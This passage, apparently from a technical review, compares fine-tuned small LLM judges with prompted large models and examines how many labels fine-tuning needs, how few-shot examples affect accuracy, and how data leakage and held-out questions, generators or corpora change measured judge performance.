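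Two other features of the study favour fine-tuning. OpenAI's o3 had already answered "yes" to all 1,015 pairs, so the 565 pairs labelled "no" are cases that a strong model got wrong, and other models without fine-tuning would probably get them wrong too. The researchers also chose each classifier's settings and threshold by its score on the test folds, whereas the prompted models gave yes/no answers with no threshold. Setting a threshold on the probability of "yes" might have improved SaulLM's zero-shot performance somewhat.

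Disagreement over the labels also limits how high any score can go. The first two experts agreed on only 67% of pairs (a kappa of 0.33), and a third expert decided the rest. The second expert matched the final labels on about 75% of pairs, and the classifier trained on SaulLM's activations matched them on 74%.

### Small trained judges of generated text

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a judge on answers written by models. Seven small models each answered the same 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, giving 679 answers. Human experts scored every answer twice, from −2 to 2, on six criteria such as accuracy and clarity. Because the scores are graded, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but it also treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

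| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B in 4 bits, trained with augmented data | 0.577 |
| Best version trained without augmented data | 0.438 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, zero-shot | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, few-shot | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.010 |

Wang and Lee report the small model's lead over the best GPT model as 0.23 in their abstract but 0.33 in their results. The 0.33 figure matches the table.

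The train-test split is another reason to doubt the result. Wang and Lee augmented the data by rewording the instructions, changing the order of the question, context and answer, and masking some words. They set aside 10% for testing only after this step, so many test items probably had another version in the training data with the same human scores, which the model could have memorized. They also don't report grouping the data by question, so the training data almost certainly included other answers to the test questions.

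The versions trained without augmentation had no altered copies to leak, and the best of them still beat GPT-5-mini by 0.19. Augmentation added another 0.14, which could reflect better training, leakage or both. The study supports the claim that a model with 1.7 billion parameters can learn to reproduce these raters' scores on questions it has already seen. It doesn't show how well the model would score answers to a new question.

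The GPT models were also at a disadvantage because they weren't calibrated to the raters' strictness. Alpha penalises a judge that is consistently one point harsher than the raters, even if it ranks the answers perfectly. A fairer test would have used the training labels to correct the GPT scores for such differences. The few-shot prompts, which came from an automatic optimiser, should have conveyed the raters' standards, but they reduced agreement almost to chance. Such a large drop suggests a problem with these particular prompts. The study has no zero-shot score for Qwen3-1.7B because the base model couldn't produce the required scores.

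A competition allows a cleaner comparison of methods if every team receives the same labels and an outside organiser scores the results. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes one in which teams judged AI tutors' replies to students' mistakes. The leading teams' methods included prompted commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models fine-tuned with LoRA. *MSA at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one of these teams' systems, a 7-billion-parameter Mathstral model fine-tuned to answer "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The team placed in the top five for all four aspects of tutoring quality. Each dialogue had replies from several tutors, and *BD at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a validation method that kept whole dialogues together. Because the teams differed in much more than their choice of method, the results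 show only that a small fine-tuned judge can compete with large prompted ones.

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company PayPal, compares how well models of the same size answer yes/no questions with and without training on the task. One question was whether a recorded AI coding session belonged to the company's own engineering field. A stronger model provided the labels, and 44% of the 200 test sessions were "yes", so always answering "no" would have scored 56%. An openly available 4-billion-parameter judge with no training on this task got 81.5% right. After LoRA training on about 1,600 labelled sessions, a 4-billion-parameter model got 91.0% and a 27-billion-parameter model got 92.5%.

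This study also allows a rough measurement of leakage. Of the 200 test sessions, 56 looked the same to the judge as sessions in the training data. Without them, accuracy was 1.5 to 3.8 points lower, depending on the model and question, so the judges were about 5 to 14 points more accurate on those 56 sessions than on the other 144. Training still helped on the 144, and the overlap is much too small to explain a gain of nearly ten points.

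### Why examples often fail in small models

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) tested prompts with up to 100 examples. The task was to sort sentences from Texas criminal court opinions into six classes, such as fact, issue and analysis. The text is again human-written, and the labels aren't yes/no. Of the 647 test sentences, 62% were facts, so always answering "fact" would give 62% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with two prompt templates.

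| Examples | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 47.8% | not tested |
| 5 | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| 10 | not tested | 66.2% |
| 40 | not tested | 65.5% |
| 100 | not tested | 53.9% |

Adding examples never helped, but how much it hurt depended on the template. Five examples lowered the score by 15 points with the first template and by 2 points with the second. The layout of the prompt may have caused most of the larger drop, but a team that tried only the first template would blame the examples.

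Fine-tuning the same model with QLoRA on 2,585 sentences gave 85.3%. That was the best of 36 combinations of settings, apparently chosen on the same 647 sentences, and an earlier run scored 80.4%. Wang and colleagues don't report keeping sentences from the same case together, so some of the gain could come from recognising cases. Asking the model to explain each label, without fine-tuning it, gave 75.9%, which closed about half the gap between zero-shot judging and the best fine-tuned version. The same kind of prompt lowered SaulLM-7B's accuracy from 52% to 38%.

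One likely reason the examples did harm is their mix of labels. Wang and colleagues drew their examples from groups with one sentence per class, although most real sentences were facts. A model that reproduced this mix would label too few sentences as "fact". Similarly, half of the examples for the French court decisions were "yes", and they moved Llama-3.1-8B's share of "yes" answers from 22% towards 50%. This brought the share closer to the true 44%, but the Matthews correlation still fell, so the model had not become better at distinguishing "yes" cases from "no" cases.

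Larger current models can react similarly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with versions with short or long in-context material, using judges such as GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6%, 96.8% and 96.0% respectively. But 81% of the errors with the basic prompt were too lenient, compared with 52% with the longest prompt. The extra material mostly made the judges stricter. A team can get the same effect by adjusting the decision threshold, which is cheaper and easier to control.

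A second reason is that the examples may not resemble the cases to be judged. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation because their examples described general legal situations, while their test sentences came from Texas criminal courts. But choosing similar examples doesn't always help. Floro and colleagues did so for every pair and gained almost nothing. Eight examples can't show a model where to draw the line between yes and no when trained lawyers disagree on a third of the cases.

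Examples are more useful when the instructions alone lead the model to apply the wrong standard. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a passage was relevant to a search topic. They tested two sets of instructions, each with and without eight labelled passages from the same topic, four relevant and four not. For Ministral-3, which has 14 billion parameters, adding the labelled passages lowered agreement with the human labels from an alpha of 0.49 to 0.32 with one set of instructions, but raised it from 0.33, the lowest of all the zero-shot results, to 0.47 with the other. For Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, agreement changed by less than 0.03 with either set.

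A team can also train a model to make better use of examples. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) describes this for grading students' short answers, with examples included in each training prompt alongside the answer to be graded. A Llama model without fine-tuning mostly output "false" regardless of the student's answer, and so did a version trained for one pass through the data. Training for six passes clearly improved the results. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini started below the version without fine-tuning and caught up only as the number of examples increased. Since the small model needed training anyway, a team would have to check whether keeping examples in the prompt is worth the longer input.

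### How many labels fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning succeeded with the fewest labels in search, where Gienapp and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each topic. Topics here correspond to sources, and the data is split within each topic because each adapter will only judge new passages for its own topic. With 64 labelled passages per topic, the adapters agreed with the human labels at an alpha of 0.81, and with 256 at 0.88. The prompted models, which ranged from 14 billion parameters to GPT-4o, reached 0.32 to 0.58 with or without examples. They tended to judge too many passages relevant.

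Several things made this task easy to learn from few labels. The adapters started from monoT5, a small model that had already been trained to rank passages by relevance, and two of the three test collections used the same body of text as that training. One person usually labelled each topic, so there was only one standard to learn. The reported agreement also appears to cover all the labels, including those used for training, which would favour the adapters with the largest budgets. The total number of labels is also larger than it sounds, since 64 for each of 54 topics makes 3,456.

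When the labels follow many different standards, 256 labels per corpus may not be enough. For *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 corpora, each labeled with the preferred response. They used 75% of each corpus for training and the rest for testing. They tested LoRA and reweighting. In reweighting, the judge stays unchanged and compares the two responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and a logistic regression learns how much each quality should count. The table gives each judge's accuracy before training and the gain in percentage points from each method, by the number of labels per corpus.

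| Judge | Untrained | LoRA, 256 | LoRA, all | Reweighting, 32 | Reweighting, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | +1.9 | +9.2 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | −0.3 | +6.8 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | +0.2 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | −2.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +3.3 |

With 256 labels per corpus, or 4,352 in total, LoRA helped one judge slightly and harmed two. With all roughly 37,500 training pairs, it helped every judge, and the smallest gained the most. Cao and colleagues suggest that a label only shows which response is better, not why, so a model with few labels has little to guide its changes. Reweighting has only 87 weights to learn, and in a separate test with nine judges, 128 to 256 labels were enough for most of its benefit. Reweighting the six most important qualities also worked better than naming the same six in the prompt for three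 of the four judges, and the two methods were almost equal for the fourth.

Reweighting takes 174 calls per pair because the judge has to assess every quality in both response orders. It can also learn shortcuts, as with RM-Bench, a corpus where the two responses in each pair differed so clearly in style that the qualities were almost enough to predict the label. Across all 21 judges in the study, the average gain with the full training data was 5.5 points, or 4.0 without RM-Bench.

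A similar method could work for the 600 news summaries. The judge could answer five yes/no questions about whether the passage supports the names, numbers, dates, quotations and causes in the summary. A logistic regression could then combine the answers, or preferably their log-odds, into one verdict. The regression would have only six values to learn (five weights and a constant), and 480 training labels would estimate those much more reliably than 42 million adapter values. Nobody seems to have tested this with small judges on yes/no labels.

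Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested a related approach on a larger and more recent model. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. A program searched for useful questions to ask, and a logistic regression combined Jev's answers. The researchers compared this with fine-tuning on the same 500 labels, plus a validation set, for 13 tasks from published papers. They measured how much of the gap between plain zero-shot Jev and each paper's own method the alternatives closed:

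- fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa: 59%
- optimised questions with calibration: 72%
- LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B: 97%

These are medians, and most of the tasks involve human-written text and more than two labels. With 500 labels, LoRA nearly matched methods that often had far more training data, but the model had 27 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't include a generative model small enough for an ordinary graphics card.

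The base model's ability also affects how much it can gain from fine-tuning. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, trained Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters to choose from a list of options. Their main training mixture included sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On this task, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 22% to 61% for the smaller model and from 69% to 75% for the larger one. Neither model changed much on knowledge tests that the training data didn't cover. Training apparently taught the smaller model a task that the larger one could already do fairly well.

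Training on many labels from one narrow task can make a model worse at other tasks. When Li and Wagle trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on sorting messages, its accuracy on JevBench, a set of 231 varied decision questions, fell from 81% to 75%, and its "yes" answers rose from 36 to 49. Adding reasoning problems and long documents to the training data reduced the loss to about one percentage point, but the model still gave nine more "yes" answers than before training. A team that trains a judge on one kind of verdict should check its share of "yes" answers before using it for another kind.

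These results suggest choosing a method by how many labels are available. With 100 labels or fewer, the safest option is to use them to set a threshold. With a few hundred, a probe or a small regression on several answers is a strong competitor to LoRA, and the team can compare either one with LoRA on the same folds. LoRA looks most promising with a few hundred labels that follow one consistent rule, or with thousands when the material is varied.

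### Fine-tuned judges against current models

Most of the commercial models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. The strongest model Wang and Lee compared theirs against was GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, and nobody has published a rerun of their test with newer models. One of the apparent wins, in *LAMUS*, is not a valid comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% with every type of prompt, which is exactly the share of test sentences labelled "other", so the program probably failed to read Gemini's answers and recorded them all as "other".

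Šuppa and Kopčan provide the best evidence on current models. They took 46 test sets from published papers and had the September 2026 version of Jev answer without any training. Jev matched or beat the paper's own method on 12 of them. These included all eight test sets where that method had not learned from the task's own labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Recent models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft gave similar results.

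On test sets with only two labels, Jev did much better, matching or beating the paper's method on five of six. On one of the five, which tests whether summaries are factual, Jev's balanced accuracy was 77%, against 66% for the older method. The exception was LifeTox, a set of advice labelled safe or unsafe. A model trained on its labels had an F1 of 97 out of 100, averaged over the two classes, and Jev had 78. Six test sets are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a team with a plain yes/no question should try a current model before training one.

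A more capable model may not close the remaining gap, because the trained methods often had information that was missing from the prompt. In 18 of the 34 cases where Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan mainly attribute the shortfall to an unstated labelling convention. In one set of hateful posts, for example, annotators used the label "incitement to violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A model can learn such a rule by training on the labels, but no model could be expected to guess it.

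Adding sentences that stated the conventions to Jev's instructions raised its score by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for the full set of optimised questions. Some conventions may be hard to put into words, or the researchers may not have found them all. For the news summaries, a useful first step would be to read the cases where a strong untrained judge disagrees with the labels. If the labellers accepted harmless background facts, the team can add that rule to the prompt and measure how much the gap shrinks.

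A small judge can also improve without labels by reasoning before it answers. On the 231 questions of JevBench, Li and Wagle's untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.4%. LoRA training on other tasks raised this to 84.0%, a gain of only six questions. Letting the untrained model reason for up to 4,096 tokens raised it to 94.8%, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.4% without reasoning. The gain from reasoning came mainly on multi-step questions, and reasoning for 256 tokens or fewer made no significant difference. Fine-tuning therefore makes the most sense when a team needs too many verdicts to generate thousands of tokens for each, or when the labels follow a rule that the model couldn't work out by reasoning alone.

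## Experiments that hold out questions, generating models or whole corpora

The comparisons so far varied how the judge was adapted. Measuring how much worse a judge performs on unfamiliar material requires keeping the method fixed and changing only the training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with pairwise judges, which read a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and picked the better answer.

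### Separating new questions from new generators

A deployed judge can receive new questions, responses from new generators, or both. Singh and colleagues treat questions and responses as two separate distributions and change one at a time. They took their questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 fields such as law and psychology.

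The experiment divided the generators into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems at the first attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak group included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B and represented the generators a team already uses. The strong group included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B and represented later releases. Each generator answered every question 20 times, and a program checked the answers against the key. Both answers in a pair came from the same generator, so the judge couldn't choose by recognising the better model. The weak and strong sets used the same questions.

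The judges were fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. GPT-4o wrote explanations with verdicts for the training pairs, and the researchers trained the judges on these explanations in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only explanations that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of an explanation with the right verdict relative to one with the wrong verdict. The third method combined the two. Each training set had about 70,000 maths pairs or 10,000 MMLU-Pro pairs, far more than most teams have.

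The table gives the maths scores before and after training on the weak generators with the combined method. The scores are "consistent accuracy", which counts a pair as right only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score 0%. "Known" questions appeared in training, but the test used new answers to them.

| Judge | Weak generators, known questions | Weak generators, new questions | Strong generators, known questions | Strong generators, new questions |
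|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 33.9 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Ministral-8B, trained | 61.4 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, untrained | 41.0 | 40.8 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, trained | 76.9 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 65.2 |

The first column of scores is close to what a row split would measure, and the second to what a source-grouped split would measure. New questions lowered the trained judges' scores by about 5 points. Strong generators lowered them by another 3 to 6 points, so the largest judge scored almost 12 points lower when both the questions and the generators were new. Even then, the trained judges beat the untrained ones by 24 to 28 points.

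### How large the gaps are

Singh and colleagues define their measures as differences between scores. Let $A_w$ and $A_s$ be a judge's accuracy on answers from weak and strong generators, and let $J_w$ and $J_s$ be judges trained on weak and strong generators' answers, respectively. The next table averages each measure over the base models and training methods, with the range in brackets. The MMLU-Pro figures cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. All measures except the first use new questions.

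| Measure | Definition | Maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question generalisation | New minus known questions, same generators | −4.9 (−10.2 to +0.6) | −2.8 (−4.5 to −1.1) |
| Future-proofing | $A_s(J_w) - A_w(J_w)$ | −3.6 (−6.2 to −0.9) | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) |
| Refresh advantage | $A_s(J_s) - A_s(J_w)$ | +4.1 (+0.3 to +7.6) | +2.7 (+1.3 to +4.4) |
| Backward compatibility | $A_w(J_s) - A_w(J_w)$ | −1.1 (−3.3 to +2.1) | +0.7 (−0.2 to +1.4) |
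| Compatibility shift | $A_w(J_s) - A_s(J_s)$ | −1.6 (−3.4 to +1.9) | −1.0 (−2.0 to −0.4) |

Judges did worse on new questions in 29 of 30 comparisons. The untrained models' scores help check whether the new questions were simply harder. On maths, these models scored 0.3 points lower on the new questions, so nearly all of the gap came from training. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 0.8 points lower, which would account for about a quarter of the gap. With 2,500 pairs in each test, the standard error of one score is about a point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the size of any single gap.

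The largest fall was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral-Small-24B trained on strong generators with the combined method. Judges trained with SFT alone lost the least on average, but they had learned less. Mistral-Small-24B trained with SFT alone, for example, scored 47.7% on new questions. For the combined method on maths, between 11% and 24% of the improvement on known questions disappeared on new ones. A team using a row split would overstate the benefit of training by roughly that much. The judges had probably memorised some of the correct answers, since knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to it.

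Most of the drop in the future-proofing figures may not be caused by the training data. Singh and colleagues conclude from these figures that judges trained on older responses struggle with newer ones. But the untrained models also scored 3.5 points lower on the strong generators' maths answers, almost exactly the average loss of the trained judges, and on MMLU-Pro they lost slightly more than the trained ones. A wrong answer from a strong model is probably more convincing, and so harder for any judge to reject. The comparison is rough because the untrained models scored not far above 25% and had little room to fall.

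The refresh advantage avoids the problem by comparing two judges on the same answers. Training on strong generators' outputs helped in all 15 comparisons. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with the combined method, which rose from 53.3% to 60.9%. The paper's text attributes that gain to Mistral-Small-24B with DPO, but its raw scores for that judge are 65.4% and 69.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. With SFT alone, retraining added only 0.3 to 2.0 points.

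On the older generators, the retrained judges lost about a point on maths and gained slightly on MMLU-Pro, so a team could normally replace its old judge instead of keeping both. The MMLU-Pro result also suggests that strong models' answers may be better training material in general. If so, part of the gain from retraining would come from better data rather than from matching the training data to the generators being judged.

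Continuing to train the old judge on new outputs takes less compute than full retraining. Singh and colleagues tried one extra pass through the strong maths data, using DPO, and report that this nearly matched full retraining for two of the three models. Their raw scores on new questions don't support that claim.

| Judge (DPO, strong generators, new questions) | Old judge | Old judge with extra training | Retrained from the base model |
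|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Retraining from the base model was about 4 points better each time, but it also made three passes through the strong data instead of one. The gain is another reason for a team to keep its labelled data.

The two groups of generators differ in age, ability and sometimes size, so the experiment can't show what happens when a generator is new but no stronger than the old ones. It may also understate the change a team would face now, because even the strong generators date from 2024 and early 2025 and solved at most half of the maths problems.

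### Holding out a whole corpus

Two studies that trained only a small model on top of untrained judges found almost no loss on a new corpus. A larger loss would be unsurprising, because a new corpus brings new sources and often new generators and labellers.

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used 195 recorded role-plays from one German university. Students practised talking to patients about tick bites (57 sessions), parents about vaccination (53) and parents about school (85). The conversations were between people, and an expert rated each one from 1 to 5. Four LLM judges with 12 to 30 billion parameters read the transcripts and scored qualities such as empathy and structure. A small regression, the only part trained on the expert's ratings, then combined the judges' scores with measurements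 of voice and facial expression to predict those ratings.

The researchers trained it either on the two other corpora or on four fifths of the same corpus. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation with the experts, where 1 means an identical ranking.

| Training data | Full system | Judges' scores only |
|---|---|---|
| The other two corpora | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| The other two, cut to the size of an ordinary training fold | 0.506 | 0.508 |
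| The same corpus, ordinary five-fold split | 0.420 | 0.466 |

Training on other corpora gave better predictions than training on the same one. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, since the other two corpora together supplied 110 to 142 sessions and the same corpus only 42 to 68. Part of it probably comes from pooling the same-corpus predictions across five regressions, each with its own scale, which can lower a ranking measure. When Hallmen and André compared the two kinds of training within each test fold, the advantage shrank to 0.065 for the full system and 0.006 for the judges' scores alone. For text, the safest reading is that predictions were no worse on a new corpus.

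This is a favourable case because the three corpora share a university, a language and a similar idea of good counselling, and the judges were not trained on any of them, so they had no training data from them to overfit. Hallmen and André also chose the wording of the judges' prompts partly by agreement with the ratings on 30 sessions, which may have raised the scores under both kinds of training.

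The study also measured leakage directly. The ordinary folds let the same actor appear in both training and test sessions. When the researchers kept each actor in one fold, the full system's correlation on the vaccination corpus fell from 0.380 to 0.205, while the correlation using only the judges' scores fell from 0.423 to 0.401. The regression could probably identify an actor from voice and facial expression but not from a few scores for empathy and structure. On the school corpus, the correlation fell by about 0.03 for both versions. The amount of leakage therefore depends on how well the inputs identify the source, and a fine-tuned judge given the full text can identify it easily.

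Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, held out corpora of model-written and human-written text. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, has ten untrained judges, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that give graded scores. For each judge, a small classifier uses features such as text length and topic to predict whether the judge will agree with a human. For each text, the system picks the judges predicted to be most likely to agree with a human and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable judges.

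The next table compares it with a fixed jury, apparently the unweighted average of all ten judges. The figures are Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. The first three corpora test whether a retrieved passage is relevant to a question, and the other four whether a summary is supported by its source. In the ordinary split, every corpus contributed to the training, validation and test data.

| Corpus | Ordinary split: chosen jury | Ordinary split: fixed jury | Corpus held out: chosen jury | Corpus held out: fixed jury |
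|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DialSummEval | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SummEval | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The chosen jury did as well or slightly better when its classifiers had never seen the corpus, but the test items differ between the two conditions, so small differences mean little. Li and colleagues call the generalisation partial because the chosen jury lost to the fixed jury on the held-out SummEval. It also lost there under the ordinary split, so the change of corpus is probably not the cause. The paper prints the held-out HotpotQA figure as −0.92, evidently a misprint.

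A better explanation for the small losses is that the classifiers had learned little in the first place. On summaries, choosing the jury gave an overall correlation of 0.54 under the ordinary split, against 0.55 for the fixed jury. The choice helped most in judging whether answers based on retrieved documents were complete (0.50 against 0.38), but Li and colleagues report no held-out results for that task. In both studies the judgments came mostly from models that had not been fine-tuned, so we can infer little from either result about a fine-tuned judge.

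### Measuring leakage directly

A team can measure leakage by running the same cross-validation twice, once with a row split and once with a source-grouped split, and subtracting the scores. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, built this check into the tests of their company's detector of attacks on language models. The detector classifies prompts, most of them attacks, as malicious or harmless. They take 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets and compute

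$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{row}} - F_1^{\text{grouped}}$$

The grouped split keeps near-duplicate prompts, those that share about 80% of their five-character sequences, in the same fold. Both the grouped split and the row split balance the labels across folds. An earlier version balanced them only in the row split, so the difference between the splits reflected uneven folds as well as leakage.

The report gives no value for $\Delta F_1$. Its main result, an F1 of 97.4% with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, comes from the row split. Labelling every prompt an attack would already give an F1 of 84.4%. Goehausen and Sousa also compared the detector's verdicts with shuffled labels and found agreement at chance level, which they take as evidence against leakage. But any fixed set of verdicts would agree with shuffled labels only at chance level, however severe the leakage was.

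A more informative test would assign the same random label to all six summaries of a passage, with labels drawn separately for each passage, and train the judge on these labels. The judge could only score at chance with a source-grouped split, so any score above chance with a row split would come from recognising the passage.

A gap of zero is also uninformative if the data contain few repeated sources. Goehausen and Sousa point out that without near-duplicates or prompts cut into several pieces, their grouped split is equivalent to a row split. *GRADE* (2026), which predicts whether AI agents' runs succeed, makes the same point about six collections of runs. Only three of the six had tasks repeated often enough to test for leakage. In one of the others, only 26 of 574 tasks had two runs.

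A near-perfect score can also hide leakage. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained probes to distinguish the internal activations of two versions of a model, one trained on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more versions on random data unrelated to correctness and found that a probe could separate these almost perfectly too. Short or formulaic answers had produced identical activations, and splitting the data by row had put copies in both the training and test folds.

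Keeping the copies together removed this leak, but the control AUC stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random item from one class above a random item from the other. LoRA training had left a recognisable trace of its own, so the scores can't show how much the duplicates contributed. In the main experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUC by at most 0.019. The probes still did little better than chance on reworded questions, though the models in that test may have had different training settings. A small drop from grouping therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts, which later experiments test for by altering the input.

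The largest measured effect comes from a study outside language processing. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malware communicating over encrypted connections. The researchers grouped their folds correctly, but deliberately computed one kind of feature from the whole dataset before splitting it. This raised F1 by 0.28, more than any real effect in the study. The closest comparison for language-model judges is the PayPal study described earlier, where the judges were about 5 to 14 points more accurate on test sessions that matched training sessions. That difference could partly reflect easier sessions.

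### From pairs to yes/no verdicts

Singh and colleagues found gaps of about 5 points for new questions and 4 points for outdated training data, which are the best available estimates for fine-tuned judges. These may be too low for yes/no judges, because each of the pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator. A judge therefore can't benefit from two shortcuts described earlier, recognising hard questions and recognising unreliable generators.

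Pairs also hide changes in the base rate. Suppose 20% of the old generators' answers were correct and 45% of the new ones' are. If the judge's probabilities were accurate before and nothing else changed, its log-odds for "correct" would need to rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} = 1.19$$

An answer that the judge gives a 30% chance of being correct would then really have a 58% chance. With the old threshold, the judge would reject many correct answers even if it ranked answers as well as before. A team could fix this without retraining the judge by resetting the threshold on some labelled outputs from the new generators.

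Two other features of the experiment could make its gaps larger than those of a yes/no judge. Consistent accuracy counts a judgement as wrong if it changes when the answers swap places, which can't happen with a single output. Singh and colleagues left out questions that a generator always or never answered correctly, whereas real outputs include many easy cases that a judge would get right with or without having seen the question.

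Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with yes/no verdicts. A team could do so with the grid of passages and generators described earlier, but 600 summaries is a small sample for this. A gap of 5 points is about as large as the margin of error for Judge A's accuracy, so the team might well find similar scores under both splits even if there was leakage. It should use the source-grouped split anyway, and label a fresh sample whenever it adopts a new generator.

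## Tests of published fine-tuned judges on tasks they were not trained for

In the held-out experiments, judges met new questions, generators or corpora but mostly still gave the kind of verdict they had been trained to give. A team that downloads a published judge often needs it to do a different task, such as giving yes/no verdicts after training on pairs, or checking safety after training on general helpfulness. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024; formally published in 2025) tested four published judges on tasks they were not trained for. It compared them with GPT-3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The gaps between the judges and those two models are now out of date, but the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tasks still matters to anyone who fine-tunes a small model.

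### Four judges on one another's test sets

The four judges date from 2023 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters:

- **JudgeLM:** Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, fine-tuned Vicuna on pairs of answers to 100,000 questions, with GPT-4 scoring both answers.
- **PandaLM:** Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, fine-tuned LLaMA on 300,000 pairs of responses for which GPT-3.5 had picked the better one or declared a tie.
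- **Auto-J:** This judge learned from real user queries in 58 scenarios and can compare two responses or score one, according to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024).
- **Prometheus:** *Prometheus* (2023) describes a judge that learned to score single responses from 1 to 5 under written rubrics, from examples that GPT-4 had generated and scored.

Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's labels as human, but *Self-Judge* (2024) describes the model as distilled from GPT-4. If the second account is right, all four judges learned from labels from a teacher model.

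The next table shows each judge's results on every test set. The first three columns give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, with a tie allowed as an answer. The last column gives the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 (own) | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 (own) | 40.0 | 0.42 |
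| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 (own) | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 (own) |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On their own tests, the three pairwise judges came within 2 to 7 points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. Prometheus probably did better because an earlier version of GPT-4 had supplied both its training scores and the test scores, so Prometheus had learned to score as that version did.

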